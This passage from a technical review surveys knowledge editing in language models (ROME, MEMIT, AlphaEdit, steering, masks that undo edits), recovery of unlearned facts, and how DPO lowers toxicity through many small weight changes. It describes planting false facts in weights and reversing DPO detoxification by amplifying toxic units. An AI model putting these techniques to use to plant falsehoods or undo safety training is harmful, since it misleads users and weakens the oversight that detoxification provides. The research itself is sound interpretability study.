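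Oskin also compared his single-unit edit with ROME in layer 10. The single-unit edit brought B into the top ten and increased the loss by 0.0016 nats. A rank-one edit with the readout direction as its value increased the loss by 0.068 nats to reach the same result. With the gradient-optimized value, ROME brought B to rank one and increased the loss by 0.611 nats.

This comparison favours the single unit in two ways. Layer 10 of 12 is far above the middle layers for which Meng and colleagues designed ROME. The task also puts the edit at the position where the model makes its prediction, so writing a readout direction there affects that prediction directly, which it would not do at the last subject token. The comparison between units and channels is limited in the same way because Oskin tested neither on facts whose subject comes earlier in the prompt.

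### Editing where a head looks

Changing the attention pattern along with the value path remedies this dilution in attention edits. Oskin does this by adding a term to a head's attention scores that is large at positions holding a chosen token C. The scale of the existing scores differs between heads by orders of magnitude, so he sets the term's strength in multiples of the standard deviation of the head's own scores.

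Within the right range, the new term combines with the scores the head already computes. When those scores favour nearby positions, as they often do, the head attends to recent occurrences of C. The edited head can bring a condition from earlier in the text to the current position, which a feed-forward layer cannot do by itself.

Oskin built a circuit across two layers that combines this ability with the precision of a feed-forward unit. In his example, he edited an attention head in layer 8 to fire where "did" occurs and write a random direction to the residual stream as a mark. A new unit in layer 10 reads the mark and writes the readout direction for "good". Where the head fired, "good" rose from rank 920 to 3, while elsewhere it fell from 1,751 to 1,816. The loss rose by 0.111 nats, about 3.5%.

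Layers 8 and 9 respond to the mark before layer 10 reads it, so Oskin sets the unit's read row to the average difference in layer 10's input between runs with and without the mark. The circuit's performance depended largely on how much data went into this estimate. The ratio of the target's rank elsewhere to its rank at the marked positions rose from 5.1 when the estimate used two positions to 71.6 when it used the full sample.

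He then tested the version that depends on earlier text, using 24 combinations of tokens. Across 2,400 trials, the target's median rank was 29 where C had occurred earlier and 4,970 elsewhere. For 96% of the combinations, at least one setting brought the target into the top ten, but only 54% did so with a rise in loss under 10%. The circuit shows that a lasting edit to attention can work if the pattern changes along with the content. Such an edit is still much less reliable than a feed-forward edit that depends only on the current token, and it raises loss more.

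### Thousands of edits in sequence

In practice, facts change one after another, so each new edit modifies a matrix that already contains the earlier ones. A later edit about the Louvre changes the write at "Tower" by $s(k)\,r$, where $k$ is the key for "Tower" and $r$ is the content for the Louvre. If $s(k)$ is 0.02, one such edit is harmless, but the changes from hundreds of them can add up.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. Predictions about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, as they had under ROME. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did. MEMIT was also less prone to single edits that disable the whole model, but it failed more often to insert the requested fact, as one would expect from a least-squares fit.

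AlphaEdit aims to prevent the interference by projecting the update onto the directions in key space along which ordinary keys have a numerically zero component, so that $\Delta k = 0$ for every key to be preserved. In the two-dimensional example, treating the rare unit's direction as one of these would change the row from $(0.1, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$. The write would then stay exactly the same for text that activates only the common unit and receive the full change for text that activates only the rare unit. The guarantee covers only keys like those in the sample. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the outputs for keys from earlier edits.

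Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, largely reproduced AlphaEdit's reported scores after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.3% of the edited facts. But the edits also affected neighbouring facts, and the score for preserving them fell from 89.5% in the unedited model to 69.0%. After 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give.

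GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits and Llama-3-8B to 69.4%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. They also saw the edited models produce incoherent text at 2,000 edits, a problem that probability-based scores don't detect. Llama-3-8B's general abilities did not recover, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

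They found an architectural limit in Gemma-2-2B, where only 45% of edits succeeded. This model normalizes the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the stream receives a rescaled version of $(W+\Delta)k$. They suspect that this rescaling breaks the assumption behind the closed-form update.

Another group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, traces much of the decline to the order of operations. Inserting 10,000 facts in one batch works well, but inserting them one at a time makes both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after about 2,000. The group derived a sequential update that reaches the batch solution at every step. With the two weighting constants set to one, it simplifies to

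$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top,$$

where $A_0$ holds the sum of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. The matrix $A$ accumulates the keys of all earlier edits, so each new one also avoids disturbing them. The match with the batch solution requires fixed keys and fixed target changes, which one can ensure by computing both with the original weights instead of the edited ones.

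Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the size of the edited matrix. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If edits protect earlier keys, as in AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of that number. It stays constant for the batch-equivalent update. The methods ranked in the same order by measured growth, and sharp growth in the weights coincided with the loss of general abilities.

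In Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave the new answer for 98.8% of counterfactual edits after 1,000 single edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But after 10,000 edits, paraphrased prompts produced the new answer only 49.0% of the time, and the score for leaving unrelated predictions unchanged was 8.8%, having already been only 11.3% after 1,000. The update therefore prevents the collapse, but the edits still change predictions about other subjects.

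The proof of equivalence covers only edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's usual procedure does not meet this condition, because an edit in layer 4 changes the keys and the remaining gap in layer 5. Liu and colleagues report that their method still performs well under this procedure, sometimes better than the batch version.

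## Following a weight edit through the layers above it

ROME changes what one layer writes at the last subject token, and MEMIT does the same across a few neighbouring layers. The unedited layers above must turn the changed output into a new answer. To see how, researchers run the same prompt through the model before and after the edit and compare how much each layer contributes to the old and new answers.

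The comparison can show which attention layers carry the change to the last position, whether later feed-forward layers strengthen the new answer, and what happens to the old answer, which the unedited layers may still supply.

### One head before and after an edit

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced such a change to a single head. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium and Large, and treated each model as a graph of heads and feed-forward layers. They removed one connection at a time, a form of path patching, and kept it if removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by more than a threshold. The connections kept for a given fact form its "knowledge circuit". In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than a tenth of the graph retained over 70% of the model's original performance.

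In one example, the subject contained the word "controller" and a ROME edit made "Intel" the answer. Before the edit, head 3 in layer 15 attended to "controller" and wrote a vector that favoured the token "controller". After the edit, the same head wrote a vector that favoured "Intel", which ranked first at the last position by layer 15. The head seems to have carried over information from the subject in both cases, while the edit changed that information.

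By contrast, when feed-forward layer 0 was trained on the new fact, that layer alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10, and "Intel" ranked first from there on. Both edits also made the model answer "Intel" to a prompt about who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues suggest that an edit may add a signal to the circuit without changing the stored fact.

### Contributions to the old and new answers

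Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, made the comparison over many edits. For each layer $\ell$ and component $c$ (attention or feed-forward), they computed

$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(t) = C^{\text{edit}}_{\ell,c}(t) - C^{\text{base}}_{\ell,c}(t),$$

where $C$ is Yu and Ananiadou's score, the rise in the log-probability of token $t$ when the component's write joins the stream. They took all scores at the last position, with $t$ first as the new answer and then as the old one.

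Cao and colleagues used GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single feed-forward layer, and in-context editing. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with 16 examples. Its two runs therefore have different prompts, and some of the difference between them comes from the longer text. For each editor, they kept about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, all on facts that the unedited model got right.

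Successful edits looked similar under all four editors. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most of the new answer's rise. Feed-forward layers contributed almost nothing to it in GPT2-XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, both attention and feed-forward components had negative differences for the old answer, which Cao and colleagues call joint suppression.

For ROME and MEMIT, a large attention share is expected given the location of the edit. The fine-tuning result is more informative because the fine-tuned layer 0 in GPT2-XL processes every position, including the last. Its change could therefore have reached the prediction without passing through attention, but attention still supplied most of the rise.

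"Suppression" is harder to establish because the score uses log-probabilities, and one token's log-probability falls when another token's logit rises. Suppose the old answer has a logit of 3, the new answer has a logit of 1, and there are no other candidates. An attention write then adds 4 to the new answer's logit. The old answer's logit doesn't change, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so the write scores −2 for the old answer. A feed-forward layer that raised the old answer's logit before the edit and no longer does so also gets a negative difference. Distinguishing these cases from a write that lowers the old answer's logit would require the same comparison on logits.

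### Steering the layers that the comparison points to

Cao and colleagues tested their interpretation by trying to produce the new answer without changing any weights. Their method, MEGA, collects activations at the last position from prompts associated with the old answer and with the new one. It reduces these activations to 512 dimensions and fits a linear map from the old set to the new set. On later prompts, it applies the map in a range of layers whenever a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact.

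The map can act on the attention output, the feed-forward output, or the stream itself. "Attention plus stream" in the table means the stream just after the attention output is added to it. The scores are from the researchers' tests on 120 edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing editing methods.

| What MEGA steers | GPT2-XL, layers 15–40: edited prompt / paraphrases | LLaMA2-7B, layers 13–31: edited prompt / paraphrases |
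|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 98% / 79% | 94% / 83% |
| Attention plus stream | 99% / 93% | 99% / 91% |
| Stream | 98% / 89% | 91% / 78% |
| Feed-forward output | 3% / 3% | 0% / 1% |

The contrast between the first and last rows is the paper's best evidence that, at least with this kind of map, attention outputs at the last position can control the answer and feed-forward outputs there cannot. Feed-forward edits can still work at other positions. ROME changes a feed-forward layer at the subject, where later heads can pick up the change, and succeeds almost every time.

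Depth mattered when the map acted on attention alone. In GPT2-XL, success on the edited prompt fell to 18% in layers 0 to 25 and to about 22% in layers 31 to 47. But when the map acted on attention plus the residual stream, success in layers 31 to 47 was 100%, and an earlier method, SAKE, reached 99% by steering only the final layer. The depth at which an intervention succeeds is therefore a poor guide to where the edit takes effect, much as Hase and colleagues found for weight edits.

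Averaged over five scores, MEGA reached 0.96 in GPT2-XL and 0.95 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.62 and 0.63 for ROME. Most of this lead comes from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. In the harsher test, the prompt contains the old fact and a request to reconsider. ROME's edits held 7% of the time in GPT2-XL, while MEGA's held every time. MEGA overwrites the state at the last position on each run, after the model has processed the doubts, so this advantage may come more from the timing of the overwrite than from attention.

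### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and succeed by drawing excessive attention to the new signal, an effect they call overattention.

Researchers measured how much each layer adds to the logit of an answer, comparing the original answer in the intact model with the new answer in the edited one. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits contributed 0.13 to the original answer and 4.55 to the new one, about 35 times as much. Attention contributions spiked in the layers above. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, and the attention spike came later, at layers 19 to 21. Feed-forward contributions above the edited layer followed broadly similar curves for the original and new answers.

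The evidence from LLaMA-3.2 is weaker because its curves describe tokens that the model was unlikely to produce even after the edit. After a ROME edit, the new answer's token had an average probability of 0.0002 in LLaMA-3.2, compared with 0.87 in GPT-2 XL.

Holmov and colleagues tested whether different edits depend on the same weights by training a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the edited matrix entry by entry. They used 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, and adjusted only the mask. The training loss favored masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, and penalized masks that zeroed more than about 10% of the weights or moved the model's output away from the intact model's. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once and masked only the last of the edited layers.

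They then applied each mask to edits that had played no part in its training.

| Editor and model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top token again the same as in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
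| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the new one. The ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 on ten kinds of relation that were absent from its training. It cannot have memorized the original answers for these relations, so it must be letting through information that remains in the rest of the model. The mask also removed most of the attention spike.

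The mask does not simply take the edit out, though. If $W$ is the original matrix, $\Delta$ the edit and $K$ the mask, the layer ends up with

$$(W+\Delta)\odot K = W + \Delta\odot K - W\odot(1-K).$$

The middle term is the part of the edit that the mask keeps, and the last term is the original weights that it removes. Both are substantial. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the zeroed weights were among those that ROME had changed most. So the mask mostly removes weights that the edit had barely changed, and losing these original weights may be why the new answer is weaker.

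Two further results support this reading. Holmov and colleagues also tried simpler rules for choosing which weights to remove, one of which was to pick the largest weights in the edited matrix. Setting those weights to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their values from before the edit. Restoring them should have worked about as well if only the edit's changes to those weights mattered. The second result comes from MEMIT, which spreads each edit in GPT-2 XL over five layers, while the mask covers only one of them. Removing roughly a fifth of the change probably wouldn't reverse three quarters of the edits unless the mask also counteracts what the other four layers still add.

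The mask also made perplexity on ordinary text worse in LLaMA-3.2, raising it from 9.6 to 10.1 after ROME and from 10.8 to 12.5 after MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, it repaired some of the damage from ROME, lowering perplexity from 44.5 to 25.7, compared with 17.8 for the intact model.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask active while ROME computed and inserted new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which is too strong because 38% of edits succeeded without them. ROME's formula also assumes that every entry of the matrix can change. If the mask blanks out part of the update, the layer no longer returns the intended value, and some edits would fail whichever weights were masked. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to this.

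### What an attention spike measures

The claim that edits hijack attention depends on the difference between a head's pattern and the content it carries. Take the part of a head's write that comes from the last subject token. Its contribution to the logit of answer $t$ is

$$A\,(r_t\cdot u),$$

where $A$ is the attention weight on that token, $u$ is the vector that the head carries from there, and $r_t$ is the readout direction. Suppose $A$ is 0.2 and $r_t\cdot u$ is 1, which gives a contribution of 0.2. An edit could raise the contribution to 4 by making $r_t\cdot u$ equal to 20 and leaving the weight at 0.2. It could also double the weight to 0.4 and make $r_t\cdot u$ equal to 10. The contribution is the same in both cases, but the model looks harder at the subject only in the second.

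Holmov and colleagues measured contributions to logits, not attention weights, so the spikes they found could come from changed attention or from a stronger signal passing through unchanged attention. If an edited layer writes a signal 35 times as strong, it will cause a spike in the layers above even if every head's attention weights stay the same. Their baseline also exaggerates the contrast. The intact GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045, whereas ROME searches for a value vector that makes the new answer very likely. A strong new signal can therefore look like an abnormal mechanism when compared with the weak signal for the original answer. Cao and colleagues also scored attention by its effect on the output, so their results cannot show whether the attention weights changed either.

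Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights to explain the side effects that appear when the edited subject is in the text. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may also output "New York" as the tower's colour, or as the completion of "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

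In GPT-J, ROME hardly changed predictions about neighbouring subjects when the edited subject was absent from the prompt. When the prompt asked about another property of the edited subject, the share of cases in which the true answer ranked above the edited one fell from 80% to 12%. When the edited sentence came before a question about a neighbour, this share fell from 62% to 30%.

To locate the damage, Wang and colleagues copied outputs from the edited model into the intact one, six layers at a time, on prompts like the Louvre one. The whole edit lowered the probability of the true answer by 5.3 percentage points. Copying feed-forward outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.6 points, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.7. These effects overlap because the attention outputs change in response to the feed-forward edit.

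Wang and colleagues then compared the attention weights themselves. The edited answer was more probable on these prompts when the attention weights at the last position had shifted more, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in the two tasks. They call this shift attention drift. The largest rise in attention to the last subject token in any one head was a better predictor than the total shift over all heads in the Louvre task, and a slightly better one in the other task.

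With the best choice of layers, putting the intact model's attention weights back into ten consecutive layers of the edited model made the edited answer 54% less probable in one task and 90% less probable in the other. The content that attention carried remained as the edit had left it, so the changed attention pattern causes a good part of the damage on these prompts.

ROME's objective does not discourage such drift. The search for a value vector succeeds whenever "New York" becomes likely, whether the heads carry more information about New York or only attend more to the subject. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the search. If a head attends to the last subject token more than the most attentive head in that layer did before the edit, the penalty pulls its attention pattern back towards what it was before the edit. The table gives results for ROME without and with the penalty.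 The last two columns give the share of cases in which the true answer is more likely than the edited one.

| Model | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on paraphrases | Other properties of the subject | Neighbour after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 96.4 | 11.9 → 27.8 | 30.4 → 49.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 96.9 | 29.4 → 47.7 | 52.2 → 58.5 |
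| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 99.9 → 99.8 | 98.8 → 96.1 | 15.1 → 34.9 | 8.8 → 35.0 |

The second column is evidence against the idea that edits work by capturing attention. The penalty limits the attention pattern on the edited prompt, yet the edit succeeds just as often. The result is not conclusive, because heads below the ceiling can still shift their attention towards the subject. The search also chose the value vector under the penalty, so the vector may act more through content because it can act less through the pattern. But the result does show that an edit can succeed without extreme attention to the subject. The head that switched from "controller" to "Intel" is consistent with this, because it was already attending to the subject before the edit.

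A more direct test would hold every attention weight at its value from the intact model while the edited model answers the edited prompt. If the model still ranks "New York" first, the carried content is enough to explain the edit. Wang and colleagues did this only on the prompts that test side effects. Until someone runs the test on the edited fact, the most likely account is that later heads carry a stronger signal along routes they already used, and that drift adds to the signal and spreads it to prompts the edit should not affect.

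### When the old answer comes back

An edit that works on a plain prompt can fail when other text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025). For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but return to "Paris" if the text begins with "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?" Xie, Cao and colleagues used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing both the subject and the old answer.

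Llama 3 8B Instruct, when edited with ROME, reverted to the old answer in 55%, 62% and 38% of cases with the three openings. When edited with AlphaEdit, which had a perfect success rate on the plain prompts, it reverted in 73%, 68% and 35%. Because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which an edit by at least one of ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, these figures are not failure rates for edits in general.

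To find out where the old answer returns, they ran the edited model with and without the opening text. They then copied the state at one position from the run with the opening text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the last subject token lowered the probability of the new answer when done in the earlier layers. Copying the state at the last position of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one when done in the later layers.

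Logit lens readings suggest that the opening text weakens the edit at the subject position without bringing the old fact back there. When the opening text was present, the new answer built up more slowly in about layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below it. At the last position, feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the old answer, while a few late attention layers, such as layer 27, raised it sharply.

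Xie and colleagues then looked for individual attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1, and set those outputs to zero. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the old answer fell from 57% to 36% and the new one rose from 16% to 21%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, the old answer fell from 58% to 32% and the new one rose from 12% to 26%. These heads therefore cause part of the reversion, but in both models the old answer still scored higher than the new one without them.

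They could narrow this down further within a head. The singular value decomposition writes a head's output matrix as a sum of terms, each with its own output direction $u_i$, so that the head's write becomes

$$W_O\,x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i ,$$

where $x$ is the input to the output matrix, $v_i$ is the input direction that activates term $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Xie and colleagues kept only the 10% of terms that did most for the old answer. In one head of layer 31, the old answer was among the top five tokens of what remained in 73% of cases, and the new answer in under 2%. They had selected the terms for promoting the old answer, so the direction of this result is no surprise. Removing such terms from the important heads lowered the old answer from 61% to 49% and raised the new one from 16% to 23%.

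They conclude that these heads and directions hold the original knowledge. Their prompts allow a simpler explanation, because all three openings point to the old answer and two state it outright. A head can copy "Paris" from earlier in the prompt without any stored link between Paris and the Eiffel Tower. Replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in the opening text would distinguish between the two explanations. If the edited model then answered "Madrid" about as often as it had answered "Paris", it would be copying. If it answered "Madrid" much less often, the stored fact would have to be contributing to the "Paris" answers.

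### Why related facts do not follow

Many facts depend on others. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, a visitor would need a ticket to Italy. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to test whether an edit carries over to such consequences and leaves other facts alone. One of their edits changes who the musician Prince's sibling is, and Cao and colleagues use it to explain four of the tests:

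- an alias of the subject ("the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson")
- a step beyond the new answer ("the profession of the sibling of Prince")
- a step before the subject ("the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records", who is Prince)
- another relation of the same subject, which should stay as it was ("the mother of Prince").

They tested several editing methods on 120 edits from the benchmark to facts about well-known people and things. The table gives the percentage of tests that each edited model passed.

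| Editor and model | Edited prompt | Alias | Step beyond the answer | Step before the subject | Other relation unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 96 | 53 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 55 | 22 | 24 | 0 | 38 |
| ROME, LLaMA2-7B | 99 | 73 | 20 | 4 | 53 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA2-7B | 98 | 79 | 18 | 3 | 41 |

Models of this age and size are weak at two-step questions even without an edit, so the editing methods are not the only cause of the low scores. The formula for a rank-one edit suggests why one column is near zero. The edit changes the layer's write by $s(k)\,r$, where $s(k)$ is large only for keys that resemble the edited subject's. A prompt about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain the word "Prince". The model has to work out who the founder is, and it probably does so only after the edited layer, which is layer 5 in LLaMA2-7B. In that case, the edited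 matrix never receives a key close enough to Prince's to make $s(k)$ large, and the edit has little effect.

Questions that go a step beyond the answer, such as one about the sibling's profession, do contain "Prince" and trigger the edit. But the search chose the edit's vector to make later layers output the sibling's name. To answer the question, the model must use that name to look up the profession, and the feed-forward layers that could have done this may lie below the point where the name arrives.

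Yao and colleagues saw this failure in an attention head. They edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the official currency and the capital of his home country. The unedited model answered both questions correctly, but the edited one said "China" to both. A head at the last position that extracted the answer to the second step in the unedited model extracted "China" after the edit.

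Steering at the last position does not need the subject's key, and it did better than ROME on questions that start a step before the subject. In GPT2-XL, MEGA answered 45% of these questions correctly and SAKE answered 35%. However, MEGA's training prompts for this benchmark included ten logical implications of each edit, an advantage ROME did not have.

Edits also affect facts that they should leave alone, and this again seems to depend mainly on how similar the keys are. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predict these unwanted changes before making the edit. They run the model on two facts and, for each, take the residual stream vector at the last subject token, after the last layer that tracing links to factual recall. They then compute the cosine between the two vectors.

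Baser and colleagues tested this score, CLaRE, on 1,000 pairs of one edited and one unedited fact, with five editors in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation between the cosine and the size of the unintended change was between 0.70 and 0.92. For an older score that compares gradients, it was between 0.31 and 0.69. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of change sizes, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. CLaRE had the higher correlation in every model and with every editor.

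CLaRE predicts how much an edit will shift another fact, but not whether the shift will produce the right answer. Together with the RippleEdits scores, it suggests that an edit spreads according to how similarly the model represents two subjects, not according to which facts logically follow from the edit. In an example from Baser and colleagues, an edit to a political fact changes the answer to an unrelated question about music, but does not affect what the model says about the founder of Paisley Park Records, although it should.

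### Suppressed or overwritten?

An edit's failure to reach related facts doesn't show whether it suppressed the old fact or overwrote it, though Holmov and colleagues take it as a sign of suppression. Even if an edit had erased every trace of the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, it would not have changed the language, currency or railway stations the model associates with the tower, because those are separate associations, many of which depend on other keys or layers.

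A ROME edit overwrites the value that the edited matrix returns for the subject's key. If other layers also supply the old answer, they will continue to do so. Whether the edit counts as overwriting or suppression therefore depends on whether one looks at that matrix or at the whole model.

The word "suppression" also covers two mechanisms. Later layers might lower the old answer's logit, or the new answer might simply get a higher one. There is some evidence of the second in GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited feed-forward layers contributed more to the old answer's logit than they had before the edit, so in those layers, at least, the edit did not work by lowering it. That makes sense if the old and new answers are of the same type, such as two cities, because a vector that promotes one is likely to promote the other a little.

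The best evidence that old facts survive is that the mask works on unseen edits, where it restores answers that neither the prompt nor the mask's training supplied. This holds even though the mask removes original weights along with the edit. Xie and colleagues' prompts are weaker evidence because they contain the old answer. The conclusion that old facts survive doesn't depend on the edit having captured attention, since an ordinary head carrying a stronger signal would hide the old fact just as well.

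The same question arises with unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen information through training rather than a formula. Xie and colleagues applied their method to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after unlearning. When the information came back, the model gave the supposedly forgotten answer an average probability of 54%. Removing the top 10% of singular directions in the responsible heads lowered this to 29%.

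## Fine-tuning as many small edits at once

ROME computes one change to one matrix. Fine-tuning adjusts many matrices at once, each by a small amount, over many steps. The individual changes still look much like rank-one edits. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the input $k_p$ at position $p$, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, and this changes its output on any other input $k$:

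$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p\,k_p^\top , \qquad \Delta W\,k = -\eta\sum_p (k_p\cdot k)\,g_p .$$

Each position in the training text contributes one outer product. The sum has no covariance term like ROME's to protect ordinary text, so every input that overlaps with the training inputs receives some of the change. (Adam and similar optimizers rescale the step entry by entry, so the outer products are no longer exact.)

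Training also changes the recursion for the difference between two streams, because the layers above an edit now have new weights too. Let $B_\ell(x)$ be everything that block $\ell$ of the base model writes when it receives the stream $x$, and let $\tilde B_\ell$ be the same for the tuned model. If the embeddings stay fixed, the final difference is

$$D_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \underbrace{\big[\tilde B_\ell(\tilde x_{\ell-1}) - B_\ell(\tilde x_{\ell-1})\big]}_{e_\ell} \;+\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big[B_\ell(\tilde x_{\ell-1}) - B_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\big].$$

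The term $e_\ell$ comes from the block's new weights. The other bracket is what the old weights would have produced in response to the changed input.

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 logits in a model with 24 blocks, and fine-tuning makes each of the 48 attention and feed-forward layers shift the gap by 0.05 towards "Rome" (the numbers are invented). One layer's change alone raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.119 to 0.125. All 48 together shift the gap by 2.4, so "Rome" leads by 0.4 and has a probability of 0.60. If the changes had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.35, but they tend to shift the gap in the same direction because the gradients for all the layers come from the same loss.

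Small shifts can also add up to switch a unit off. Suppose a ReLU unit in block 20 normally has an input of 0.5 and adds 2 logits to an unwanted token. If each of the 19 blocks below lowers that input by 0.03, it falls to −0.07 and the unit outputs zero. One block's shift alone would lower the unit's contribution by only 0.12 logits.

### Preference training and toxicity

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable than under a frozen copy of the original model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT2-medium less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453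 to 0.208.

The weights had barely changed. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, though a cosine of 0.99 still allows a perpendicular change 14% as long as the vector. The norms also differed by less than 0.00001 on average, except in the unembedding matrix.

To see what the changes did together, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic text from the final residual stream. They then selected the 128 feed-forward units whose write columns were most similar to the classifier's direction. Fine-tuning left these columns almost the same, but the units fired less. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic units, the stream had moved in a consistent direction, out of the region where that unit fires.

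Part of this movement came from inactive units. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive unit a small negative output instead of zero. In the layers approaching layer 19, most write columns had shifted against the direction the stream moved. Multiplying such a shift by a negative activation reverses it, so the column's change pushes the stream in the direction it moved. Tens of thousands of units can each contribute a little this way. The comparison covers only feed-forward write columns, so attention's share of the movement remains unknown.

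Lee and colleagues also reversed the drop in toxicity by making the read rows of seven toxic units ten times as long. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, so the units can still write toxic content. But amplifying them would probably make the untuned model more toxic too, so this test doesn't show that DPO works mainly by keeping them inactive.

### How much the toxic units explain

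*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim in four models. The researchers set the 256 most toxic units of the base model to their average activations in the DPO-tuned model and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The rest involved small changes in all the feed-forward units, with activations in Llama shifting by an average of 0.66%. In each model, between 52% and 58% of units moved the stream away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, so the net effect was the difference between two large opposing sums.

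A unit moves the stream away from toxicity if its write column points towards toxicity and its activation falls, or if the column points the opposite way and its activation rises. Yang and colleagues split these two kinds of unit into four groups by whether the original activation was positive or negative. They then set the activations of all four groups in the base model to their tuned values.

In a further test that used no information from the tuned model, they took the 55% of units in each group that aligned best with the toxicity classifier and changed those units' activations by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity.

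| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic units at tuned values | Four groups at tuned values | 1% changes to 55% of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The last column is the most direct evidence that changes too small to matter individually can add up to a large change in behaviour. However, for all four models, the edited version's outputs matched reference text somewhat less closely than those of the base or DPO version.

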